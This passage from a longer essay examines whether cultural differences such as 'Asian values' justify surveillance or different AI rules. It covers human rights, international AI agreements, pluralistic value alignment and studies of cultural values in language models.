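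Their reply shows that a shared norm can last, but Wong had asked whether it would still mean anything. In 2019 an institute in Beijing published AI principles calling for respect for "human privacy, dignity, freedom, autonomy and rights", and ÓhÉigeartaigh and colleagues saw substantial overlap with principles from elsewhere. China's science ministry also referred to human rights in its own AI principles that year. MERICS, a German institute that studies China, warned that the ministry's use of the term does not imply support for liberal democratic values. It also said that "societal security" in the same text means putting collective wellbeing, as the Communist Party defines it, ahead of individual freedoms. If so, Chinese and European officials could sign the same sentence and pursue opposite policies, as governments could with paragraph 8 of the Bangkok Declaration.

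Wong's objection is weaker against Sunstein's idea than against Taylor's, because a rule about a particular case leaves less to interpret. In November 2024 Joe Biden and Xi Jinping agreed that humans, not AI, should control any decision to use nuclear weapons. They did not need to share a view of human dignity to agree on this. But neither side can easily check whether the other is keeping the agreement.

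### Culture as an excuse

In *Cultural Differences as Excuses?*, Pak-Hang Wong (2020) considered whether culture can justify abuse and described two ways someone might argue that it can. One is to claim that the local culture lacks the value at stake, for example that people there do not care about privacy. The other is to claim that the culture holds a conflicting value, for example that state intervention is good.

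The first excuse, that people do not care about privacy, is a factual claim, and evidence such as Guo's lawsuit counts against it. The second, that they rank order above privacy, is consistent with that evidence, because someone may value privacy and still value order more. Lee used this second excuse to defend compulsory drug tests. Answering it requires asking who ranked the values and whether the people who lose privacy were free to object.

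A common response to both excuses is to base the rules for AI on universal human rights, but Wong found this insufficient. Human rights theorists had long recognised the importance of cultural differences, but those applying human rights to AI had neglected them, so their approach might not transfer easily outside the West. It was also philosophically incomplete because it did not explain what role, if any, culture should play in human rights. The philosopher Mark Coeckelbergh (2025) restates this argument and adds that Western countries have often shaped the human rights agenda, and that cultures which emphasise the community more might not consider individual rights important at all. But he also warns against using the mere existence of cultural differences as an excuse.

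Wong considered human rights a useful global framework that needs to put more emphasis on cultural values, according to Aggarwal's summary in *Introduction to the Special Issue on Intercultural Digital Ethics* (2020). The difficulty is that someone must then decide when culture is shaping how a right applies and when it is being used to excuse a violation. Donnelly's distinction between the concept of a right and its implementation helps with this decision. Under that distinction, a country could choose its own regulator, or its own limit on how long police may keep camera footage, but it could not exempt the police from the right to privacy. Wong's follow-up chapter, *Global Governance of AI, Cultural Values, and Human Rights* (2025), still lists open questions alongside possible responses.

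### Whether culture explains surveillance

Differences in AI surveillance across Asia match political institutions more closely than cultural heritage. In Lei and Lin's comparison, China is at one end, Japan, South Korea and Taiwan are at the other, and India and Singapore are in between, although Lee had grouped Chinese, Koreans and Japanese together at the core of his East Asia. Taiwan is the hardest case for the claim that Asian culture favours surveillance. Most of its people are of Chinese descent, yet its constitutional court struck down compulsory fingerprinting for identity cards in 2005.

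Singaporeans have also objected to surveillance. During the pandemic, ministers promised to use data from TraceTogether, a contact-tracing system, only to trace infections. In January 2021 the government admitted that the police could use the data in criminal investigations and had already done so in a murder case. After an outcry, Parliament limited such use to seven kinds of serious crime. Singapore's official values put society before self, but many Singaporeans evidently minded that the government had broken a promise about their data.

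Evidence from outside Asia does not support the cultural explanation either. The American political scientist Steven Feldstein counted at least 75 countries using AI surveillance in 2019, including 51 percent of advanced democracies but only 37 percent of closed autocracies. Countries can own the equipment without using it for repression, so his count probably reflects wealth more than respect for rights. But it does show that AI surveillance is not specific to any one culture. Chinese companies supplied 63 countries, many of which have little in common with China. The Lowy Institute, an Australian think tank, warns that if Asia-Pacific governments do not set norms for surveillance, those norms will be determined by software defaults and procurement contracts. Norms that come with imported equipment can hardly reflect the buyer's traditions.

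The best evidence for the cultural case comes from public opinion. For *Between security and convenience*, Kostka, Steinacker and Meckel (2021) surveyed people online in four countries and found that acceptance of facial recognition was generally highest in China and lowest in Germany, with Britain and the United States in between. About 6,500 people took part, according to Freie Universität Berlin's *The End of Anonymity?*. Sixty-seven percent of the Chinese respondents, 47 percent of the Americans and 38 percent of the Germans found the technology acceptable.

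These figures do not show that Chinese culture favours surveillance. A third of the Chinese respondents did not accept the technology, and the samples reflected only each country's internet users. People who trust government institutions are generally more willing to accept facial recognition in public places, so the gap may reflect trust more than a difference in the priority people give privacy. *Digital doubters in different political and cultural contexts* (Kostka, 2023) found a small but significant group, overlooked in earlier studies, who doubted technologies such as facial recognition and social credit.

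Chinese respondents may also have been reluctant to say what they thought. Researchers can estimate this with a list experiment. Half the respondents see a list of harmless statements, the other half see the same list with a sensitive statement added, and everyone reports only how many they agree with. The difference between the two averages gives the share who agree with the sensitive statement, without revealing any individual's answer. Darrel Robinson and Marcus Tannenberg used this method in China and found in 2019 that direct questions overstated support for the regime by roughly 25 percentage points. A bias of that size would more than account for the 20-point gap between China and the United States, though facial recognition is probably a less sensitive subject than the regime.

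Censorship also limits what respondents know. Xu Xu, Genia Kostka and Xun Cao reported in 2022 that Chinese students became less supportive of social credit after learning how the state could use it for repression. Some of the approval recorded in surveys may therefore depend on respondents not knowing about this potential use.

A Confucian can object to surveillance without borrowing from Western liberalism. In the *Analects*, Confucius teaches that people governed by regulations and punishments will stay out of trouble but have no sense of shame, while people led by virtue and ritual will feel shame and correct themselves. Cameras linked to automatic penalties are a modern version of the first method. According to the *Doctrine of the Mean*, another classic text, a good person should be watchful over himself when he is alone, which is hard to practise under constant observation. Confucius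 also thought an honest son should cover for a father who had stolen a sheep, which the son could not do if a camera had recorded the theft.

The Confucian argument against surveillance would not rule out a camera in a bank, because Confucians accepted that some people need punishment. China also has an old tradition in favour of surveillance. Shang Yang, a minister of the fourth century BC, organised households into groups and held their members responsible for one another's crimes. A government that defends its cameras by citing Chinese tradition is choosing Shang Yang over Confucius, and still has to justify that choice.

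### Sovereignty in the rules for AI

In October 2023 Xi announced China's Global AI Governance Initiative. In it, China calls for all countries to have equal rights to develop and use AI, "regardless of their size, strength, or social system", and opposes using AI to interfere in other countries' internal affairs. This wording protects governments from exclusion, whereas the delegates in Vienna had used a similar phrase thirty years earlier to deny governments an excuse for violating rights.

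In an action plan of July 2025, China again called for respect for national sovereignty, and also for more diverse training data and protection of the diversity of civilisations. This is close to what governments wrote in Bangkok about non-interference and national and regional particularities. But China does not claim to speak for Asia in either text, or rank the community above the individual. It appeals to developing countries everywhere with a complaint much like Mahathir's, that a few powerful states make the rules. Of the four claims in the Asian values case, the one about standing has carried over most clearly into China's AI diplomacy.

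The complaint again has some merit. *How could the United Nations Global Digital Compact prevent cultural imposition* argues that regional perspectives should shape global AI rules, so that the rules do not impose one culture's concepts on countries at a disadvantage in international forums. But a government that had a fair share in writing the rules would still be open to criticism for breaking them. In its 2019 principles, China's science ministry called for international cooperation "with full respect for each country's principles and practices". ÓhÉigeartaigh and colleagues quoted this as support for working out where countries need to agree and where they may differ, but a government could equally cite it to keep its police cameras out of international discussions.

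In 2024, the Association of Southeast Asian Nations (ASEAN), whose members include Singapore and Malaysia, published its *Guide on AI Governance and Ethics*. The guide is voluntary and mainly for businesses, so it does little to restrain state surveillance. Its seven principles, which include transparency, fairness, privacy and accountability, are close to those that Western governments endorse. Reuters reported that a draft asked companies to consider countries' cultural differences, but the principles contain nothing like Singapore's official values.

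### Agreements since 2020

ÓhÉigeartaigh and colleagues recommended that academics do joint research, translate important papers, hold conferences that move between continents, and set up exchanges for doctoral students and young researchers. They thought it might be easiest to agree first on avoiding threats to safety and security. They also pointed out that networks of experts had helped bring about nuclear arms control between Washington and Moscow and had helped protect the ozone layer.

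The Singapore Consensus on AI safety research supports that view. In April 2025 more than 100 people from 11 countries, including leading American and Chinese researchers, met in Singapore to agree on research priorities. They chose assessing the risks of AI systems, building trustworthy systems, and monitoring and controlling systems in use. They noted that rival aircraft makers already cooperate on safety. The participants did not need to share a view of liberty to agree on these priorities. But they could not commit their governments, and a programme for testing AI models raises few of the questions that divided the delegates in Vienna.

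Influencing powerful states and companies has proved harder. ÓhÉigeartaigh and colleagues cited the 2017 treaty banning nuclear weapons as proof that countries can agree without sharing fundamental values, but no nuclear-armed state has joined it. They also cited Google's decision not to renew a Pentagon contract after more than 4,000 employees protested in 2018. In 2025 Google dropped its pledge not to develop AI for weapons or for surveillance that violates international norms.

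Governments cooperated more readily at first. The United States and China both signed the Bletchley Declaration on AI risks in 2023, and in 2024 each co-sponsored the other's resolution on AI in the UN General Assembly. But at a summit in Paris in February 2025, the United States and Britain refused to sign a statement on inclusive and sustainable AI that China, India and Japan had signed. France, Germany and Canada also signed, so a clash between Eastern and Western values cannot explain the split.

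In August 2025 the General Assembly created a scientific panel of 40 experts and a Global Dialogue on AI Governance, both limited to non-military uses of AI. It scheduled the dialogue for Geneva in July 2026 and New York in 2027. Every government may take part, which partly answers Mahathir's complaint, but each session is meant to produce a summary by the chairs, not binding rules. That September, the White House's science adviser told the Security Council that the United States rejected centralised international control of AI. The Assembly appointed the panel in February 2026 by 117 votes to two, with the United States and Paraguay voting against.

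The American government understood the proposal and opposed it, so more translations and exchanges would probably not have changed its vote. ÓhÉigeartaigh and colleagues had acknowledged that power and political tension were also barriers, but left them largely to later research. Coeckelbergh considers politics the main obstacle to a global AI ethics. He suggests that if moral dialogue fails, countries could still accept a minimal contract on AI for the sake of peace and survival. Such a contract would be closer to a truce than to an overlapping consensus, and countries competing to build the most powerful AI are trying to become strong enough to break it.

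## Whose values AI models should follow, 2020–2026

A chatbot has to respond somehow when a user raises a disagreement that governments can leave out of a treaty. A student in Jakarta might ask a chatbot whether to take a job abroad or stay and look after her parents, or whether the police should scan faces in the street. Any answer gives some weight to family, order and individual liberty, the values that Lee and his critics argued about. The company that built the chatbot may be in California or Hangzhou, and the student had no say in how it weighed those values.

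Value alignment means making AI systems act in accordance with human values. In *Artificial Intelligence, Values, and Alignment* (2020), the DeepMind philosopher Iason Gabriel divided it into a technical part, how to make a system follow values reliably, and a normative part, which values those should be. Developers of language models, the systems behind chatbots, often handle the technical part by asking people to compare a model's answers and then training the model to produce the kind they preferred. The result depends on who these raters are. Agarwal, Shukla and colleagues note in *PLURAL* (2026) that even a dataset with raters from 75 countries drew more than 40 percent of them from the United States and Britain.

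Gabriel doubted that engineers could finish the technical work first and then add whatever values they liked. One common method, training a system to maximise a score, is a better fit for moral theories that add up benefits than for theories of rights, which forbid some acts however large the benefit. If he is right, this method favours the kind of reasoning Lee used to defend his urine tests, which weighed a gain in order against a loss of privacy.

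### Human rights as a shared target

Gabriel wanted developers to look for principles that people with different beliefs could accept as fair, rather than for the one true moral theory. Even if developers found that theory, they could not persuade everyone else, and building it into AI would impose it on people who disagreed. One candidate is whatever principles of justice prevail in the society where a system operates, but he thought this approach had limits because some societies widely support oppressive practices, decent societies still come into conflict, and advanced AI may be hard to divide up by country. He also denied that "whoever happens to govern a territory" acquires the right to decide how AI is used there.

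He argued that human rights could serve as a shared target because an overlapping consensus already supports them, with justifications in African, Islamic, Western and Confucian thought. He thought that rights against interference, such as the right not to be assaulted, have wide support but give an AI system little guidance about what to aim for, while rights to goods such as health care give more guidance but have less support. The governments that met in Bangkok in 1993 did not fit this pattern well, since they wanted more emphasis on economic rights and resisted pressure over free speech, which is a right against interference. Human rights also mainly concern how states treat people, so someone still has to work out what those rights require of a chatbot.

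In *A Human Rights-Based Approach to Responsible AI*, Prabhakaran, Mitchell, Gabriel and colleagues (2022) defended the proposal against the objection that moral norms vary too much between cultures. They relied on Donnelly's "relative universality", which allows local values to shape how universal rights are applied. They answered the charge of neo-imperialism by conceding that Western states had sometimes used human rights for political ends, but noting that anti-colonial movements and opponents of authoritarian governments had used them too. They also noted that the committee that drafted the Universal Declaration included members from China, Lebanon and India. This weakens Mahathir's complaint that the great powers had framed it, though three members could hardly speak for the colonies that had no seat.

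Prabhakaran and colleagues called human rights necessary but not sufficient for ethical AI. The right to privacy, for example, is a good reason for a model to refuse to help police track a government's critics. But chatbots soon get questions that no human right settles, such as whether a student should leave her parents.

### Three forms of pluralism

When rights don't settle a question, developers commonly fit a model to the average rater's preferences, which treats disagreement as noise. *A Roadmap to Pluralistic Alignment* (Sorensen, Moore and colleagues, 2024) argued that models should instead serve people with differing values, and defined three forms of this pluralistic alignment.

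In Overton pluralism, a model gives the whole range of reasonable answers. The name comes from the "Overton window", the range of policies the public considers acceptable. In steerable pluralism, a model answers from a chosen perspective, such as a religion, a philosophy or a country. In distributional pluralism, a model gives each answer as often as a particular population does, so if 30 percent of that population would answer yes, the model answers yes 30 percent of the time. Someone still has to decide which answers count as reasonable, which perspectives a user may choose and which population the model should match.

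Steering a model by nationality may achieve little, as an invented example shows. Suppose 60 of 100 people in country A favour a surveillance measure, as do 45 of 100 in country B. Across both countries, 105 people favour it and 95 oppose it, so a model that gives everyone the overall majority's answer misrepresents 95 people. A model that gives each country its own majority's answer misrepresents the 40 opponents in A and the 45 supporters in B, or 85 people. With national answers, the model represents the 55 opponents in B instead of the 45 supporters there, a net gain of ten.

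The gain is so small because people within a culture differ, as Sen pointed out. Steering by nationality works well only when countries differ greatly and people within each country mostly agree. If 95 of 100 people favoured the measure in A and only five of 100 in B, national answers would misrepresent ten people, while any single answer would misrepresent 100. Defenders of Asian values often wrote as if countries differed this sharply and had this little internal disagreement.

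The other two forms do not solve the problem when a model must give one answer. A model that answered at random in proportion to the views in each country would contradict a user in A 48 percent of the time and a user in B 49.5 percent of the time. On average, it would contradict between 97 and 98 people, slightly more than the single global answer would. Matching a population is useful for simulating a poll, which is one of the uses Sorensen and colleagues had in mind, but not for advising one person. Setting out both views misrepresents nobody and suits a student who wants to think the matter through, but it does not help a city that has to decide whether to put up the cameras.

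### What tests of language models have found

If culture shapes models as the Asian values argument would suggest, Chinese models should rank family, community and order higher than American models do. *Cultural Value Alignment in Large Language Models* (Segerer, 2025) compared China's DeepSeek R1 with ChatGPT 4o and Gemini 2.0, using a 40-item questionnaire by the psychologist Shalom Schwartz. Each item describes a person, for example someone who wants to be in charge, and the respondent rates its similarity to that person from one to six.

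Segerer expected DeepSeek to rate concern for others higher and power and achievement lower. Only the second prediction held, and the estimate is very imprecise. DeepSeek's odds of giving power and achievement items a higher rating were about an eighth of what its ratings in general would predict, with a plausible range from less than a hundredth to nine tenths. The low ratings may also have a cause other than culture, since DeepSeek tended to explain that, as an AI, it had no personal ambitions.

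The study uses Chinese Confucianism to represent Asian value systems in general, although even Lee came to distinguish the two. The three models gave fairly similar ratings to the items on security, conformity and tradition, which are closest to what Lee defended.

Liu, Gu and colleagues (2025), in *Cross-Cultural Value Alignment Frameworks for Responsible AI Governance*, brought together earlier tests of more than 20 Chinese and Western models. The two groups had similar preferences in a set of moral dilemmas. Overall, the models chose the community over the individual in 72 percent of cases and truth over loyalty in 93 percent. So the American models also put the community first, and the Chinese models put truth before loyalty, unlike Confucius in the story of the stolen sheep. Liu and colleagues concluded that neither the Chinese nor the Western models work reliably across cultures.

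The way researchers ask a model about its values may affect the answer as much as which model they test. Khan, Casper and Hadfield-Menell (2025), in *Randomness, Not Representation*, tested five leading models of the time, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet. They reversed the order of the answer options, or asked for a number instead of words, without changing what the question meant. On a scale from 0 to 1, the average answer often moved by more than 0.114, the standard deviation between countries in human surveys.

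Khan and colleagues also told the models to answer 180 questions as people from each of 15 countries would. With a standard prompt, the models' answers were on average 6.14 times as far from human answers as one country's answers were from another's. Using software to optimise the prompt cut this to 1.94 times. On those figures, a poll from another country would on average have been a better guide to what people in a country such as Indonesia think than a model told to answer as one of them.

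An earlier study had reported that GPT-4o valued lives in some countries above lives in others. Khan and colleagues repeated the comparison with a "no preference" option, and GPT-4o chose it every time. Emmerson's critics had objected to his survey on similar grounds.

*Rethinking AI Cultural Alignment* (Bravansky, Trhlik and Barez, 2025) found a milder effect of the same kind. When GPT-4o answered as a Chinese person would, its similarity to real Chinese answers was 0.60 if it chose immediately and 0.68 if it reasoned first. That difference is larger than the gap between its scores for China and the United States when it chose immediately, though the margins of error overlap. Developers have since replaced the models in these studies, and Khan and colleagues did not consider such tests fundamentally invalid. But a result like Segerer's needs to be repeated in other formats before anyone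 attributes it to culture.

Training brings a model closer to a country's values profile than prompting does. Agarwal and colleagues took 100 respondents from each of 20 countries in an international values survey and used language models to turn their answers into about 500,000 training examples. They then trained separate copies of a small Meta model, Llama 3.1, for five countries. This training cut the copies' average distance from their countries' profiles in a different study by between 15.7 percent (Japan) and 27.7 percent (India). Telling the model which country the user came from cut the distance by at most 6.3 percent. *Pluralistic Alignment in Large Language Models* (2026) notes that this test measures how well a model fits a country's profile and does not require it to match the full spread of answers there.

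The survey gives the descriptive claim some support. A simple program could identify a person's country out of five 89 percent of the time from their full set of answers, so values do vary with nationality, even if people from the same country disagree on many individual questions. But three of the five countries were India, Japan and Malaysia, and a program that accurate must have told most Indian, Japanese and Malaysian respondents apart by country, which is hard to reconcile with a single set of Asian values.

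The trained copies kept only about 18 percent of the variation between countries. *An Evaluation of Cultural Value Alignment in LLM* (2025) likewise found that models' depictions of different countries were similar and fell near the middle of the scale. Alignment training may be part of the cause. Sorensen and colleagues measured how far the distribution of models' answers was from that of survey answers, with zero meaning the two were identical. For Gemma 7B, a small Google model, the distance from Japanese answers was 0.33 before alignment training and 0.51 after. By comparison, Japanese and American answers were 0.26 apart. According to *NepPlural* (2026), Sorensen and others have since found that training models to follow instructions also makes them harder to steer.

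### Who speaks for a culture

Anyone who wants a model to follow a country's values has to learn those values from particular people. Agarwal and colleagues took their benchmark profiles from a survey of middle managers. They also asked evaluators in India, Brazil and Japan which of two answers was more typical of values in their country, and the evaluators chose the trained model's answer over the original model's about two times in three. Like Hitchcock's 1994 poll, this method records what people believe others think. Age also matters, since Liu and colleagues found that models under-represented people younger than 29 in both China and the United States.

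Even an accurate survey can record views that conflict with human rights. Some respondents thought men should have more right to a job than women, so the training data of Agarwal and colleagues include answers that defend this view. The training barely changed the models' scores on gender equality, perhaps because earlier safety training worked against it. Human rights do settle this case, since women's right to equal treatment at work does not depend on what a national majority thinks. If a majority rejected that right, a developer who copied its view would be using culture as the kind of excuse Wong described.

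Schmer-Galunder (2026), in *Culture in the Code*, asks whether machine learning researchers should have the authority to define human values. *Socially Grounded Agentic AI* (2026) criticises the three forms of pluralism for neglecting how people organise and contest values. Both points also apply to the Asian values debate of the 1990s, when officials and activists from the same countries gave opposite accounts of what their people believed.

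### The state, the user or the citizens

In China, the state decides which values AI models should follow. The country's first rules specifically for generative AI took effect on 15 August 2023, according to DLA Piper's *AI Laws of the World*. Article 4 requires generated content to uphold "core socialist values", according to Tech Jack Solutions' summary. The rules apply to services available to the public in China, including foreign ones, but not to tools that organisations use only internally.

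Further rules, for human-like AI services, took effect on 15 July 2026, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Content moderation regulation in Interim Measures*. The law firm Latham & Watkins reports that they ban content that violates socialist core values, incites subversion of state power or promotes "historical nihilism", the Communist Party's term for accounts of the past that undermine its own. China's legislature included AI legislation in its 2026 work plan, but Legal 500's *Topics and Regulatory Trends in China's AI Governance* reports no official draft.

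The Chinese Communist Party lists twelve core socialist values, including democracy, freedom, equality, harmony and patriotism. Most governments could endorse most of these words, so it matters who interprets them.

The best case for China's approach is that somebody has to set limits on systems that millions of people consult, and a government at least publishes its rules. Otherwise companies would decide, including foreign ones whose raters are mostly Western. Gabriel also found it appealing to align AI with the surrounding society's principles, but only if those principles had the right kind of support from the people living under them. China's government cannot show that its principles have that support, because its citizens cannot vote it out, surveys overstate its popularity, and its rules stop chatbots from helping people argue against it.

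Letting each user choose a model's values avoids speaking for a whole nation. *AI Alignment Breaks at the Edge* (2026) describes steering as a form of user sovereignty and warns that one-size-fits-all alignment leads to a tyranny of the majority. A Confucian and a libertarian in Seoul could each get advice that suits them without having to accept a stranger's idea of Korean values. But one person's choice can affect others. A father could set the family's chatbot to teach his daughter that women should not work. Companies would also still choose the defaults, which many users would never change.

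Citizens could set the defaults and limits by voting or deliberation. Gabriel thought this could give the principles a legitimacy that good arguments alone cannot. In 2023 Anthropic, the American company that makes Claude, asked about 1,000 Americans to help write principles for a chatbot and trained an experimental model on those principles. For a model used worldwide, people would first have to agree on who votes. With one vote per person, India and China together would have about a third of the votes, while with one vote per state, Tuvalu would have as many votes as either.

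Voting may also fail to produce a ranking of values. Suppose a third of voters put order first, then privacy, then free speech. Another third put privacy first, then free speech, then order, and the rest put free speech first, then order, then privacy. Two thirds then prefer order to privacy, two thirds prefer privacy to free speech, and two thirds prefer free speech to order, so the majority has no consistent ranking for a model to follow. Elected legislatures face the same problem and manage partly because the losers can campaign and vote again. Campaigning requires free speech, so a fair vote on AI's values could not put free speech at risk.
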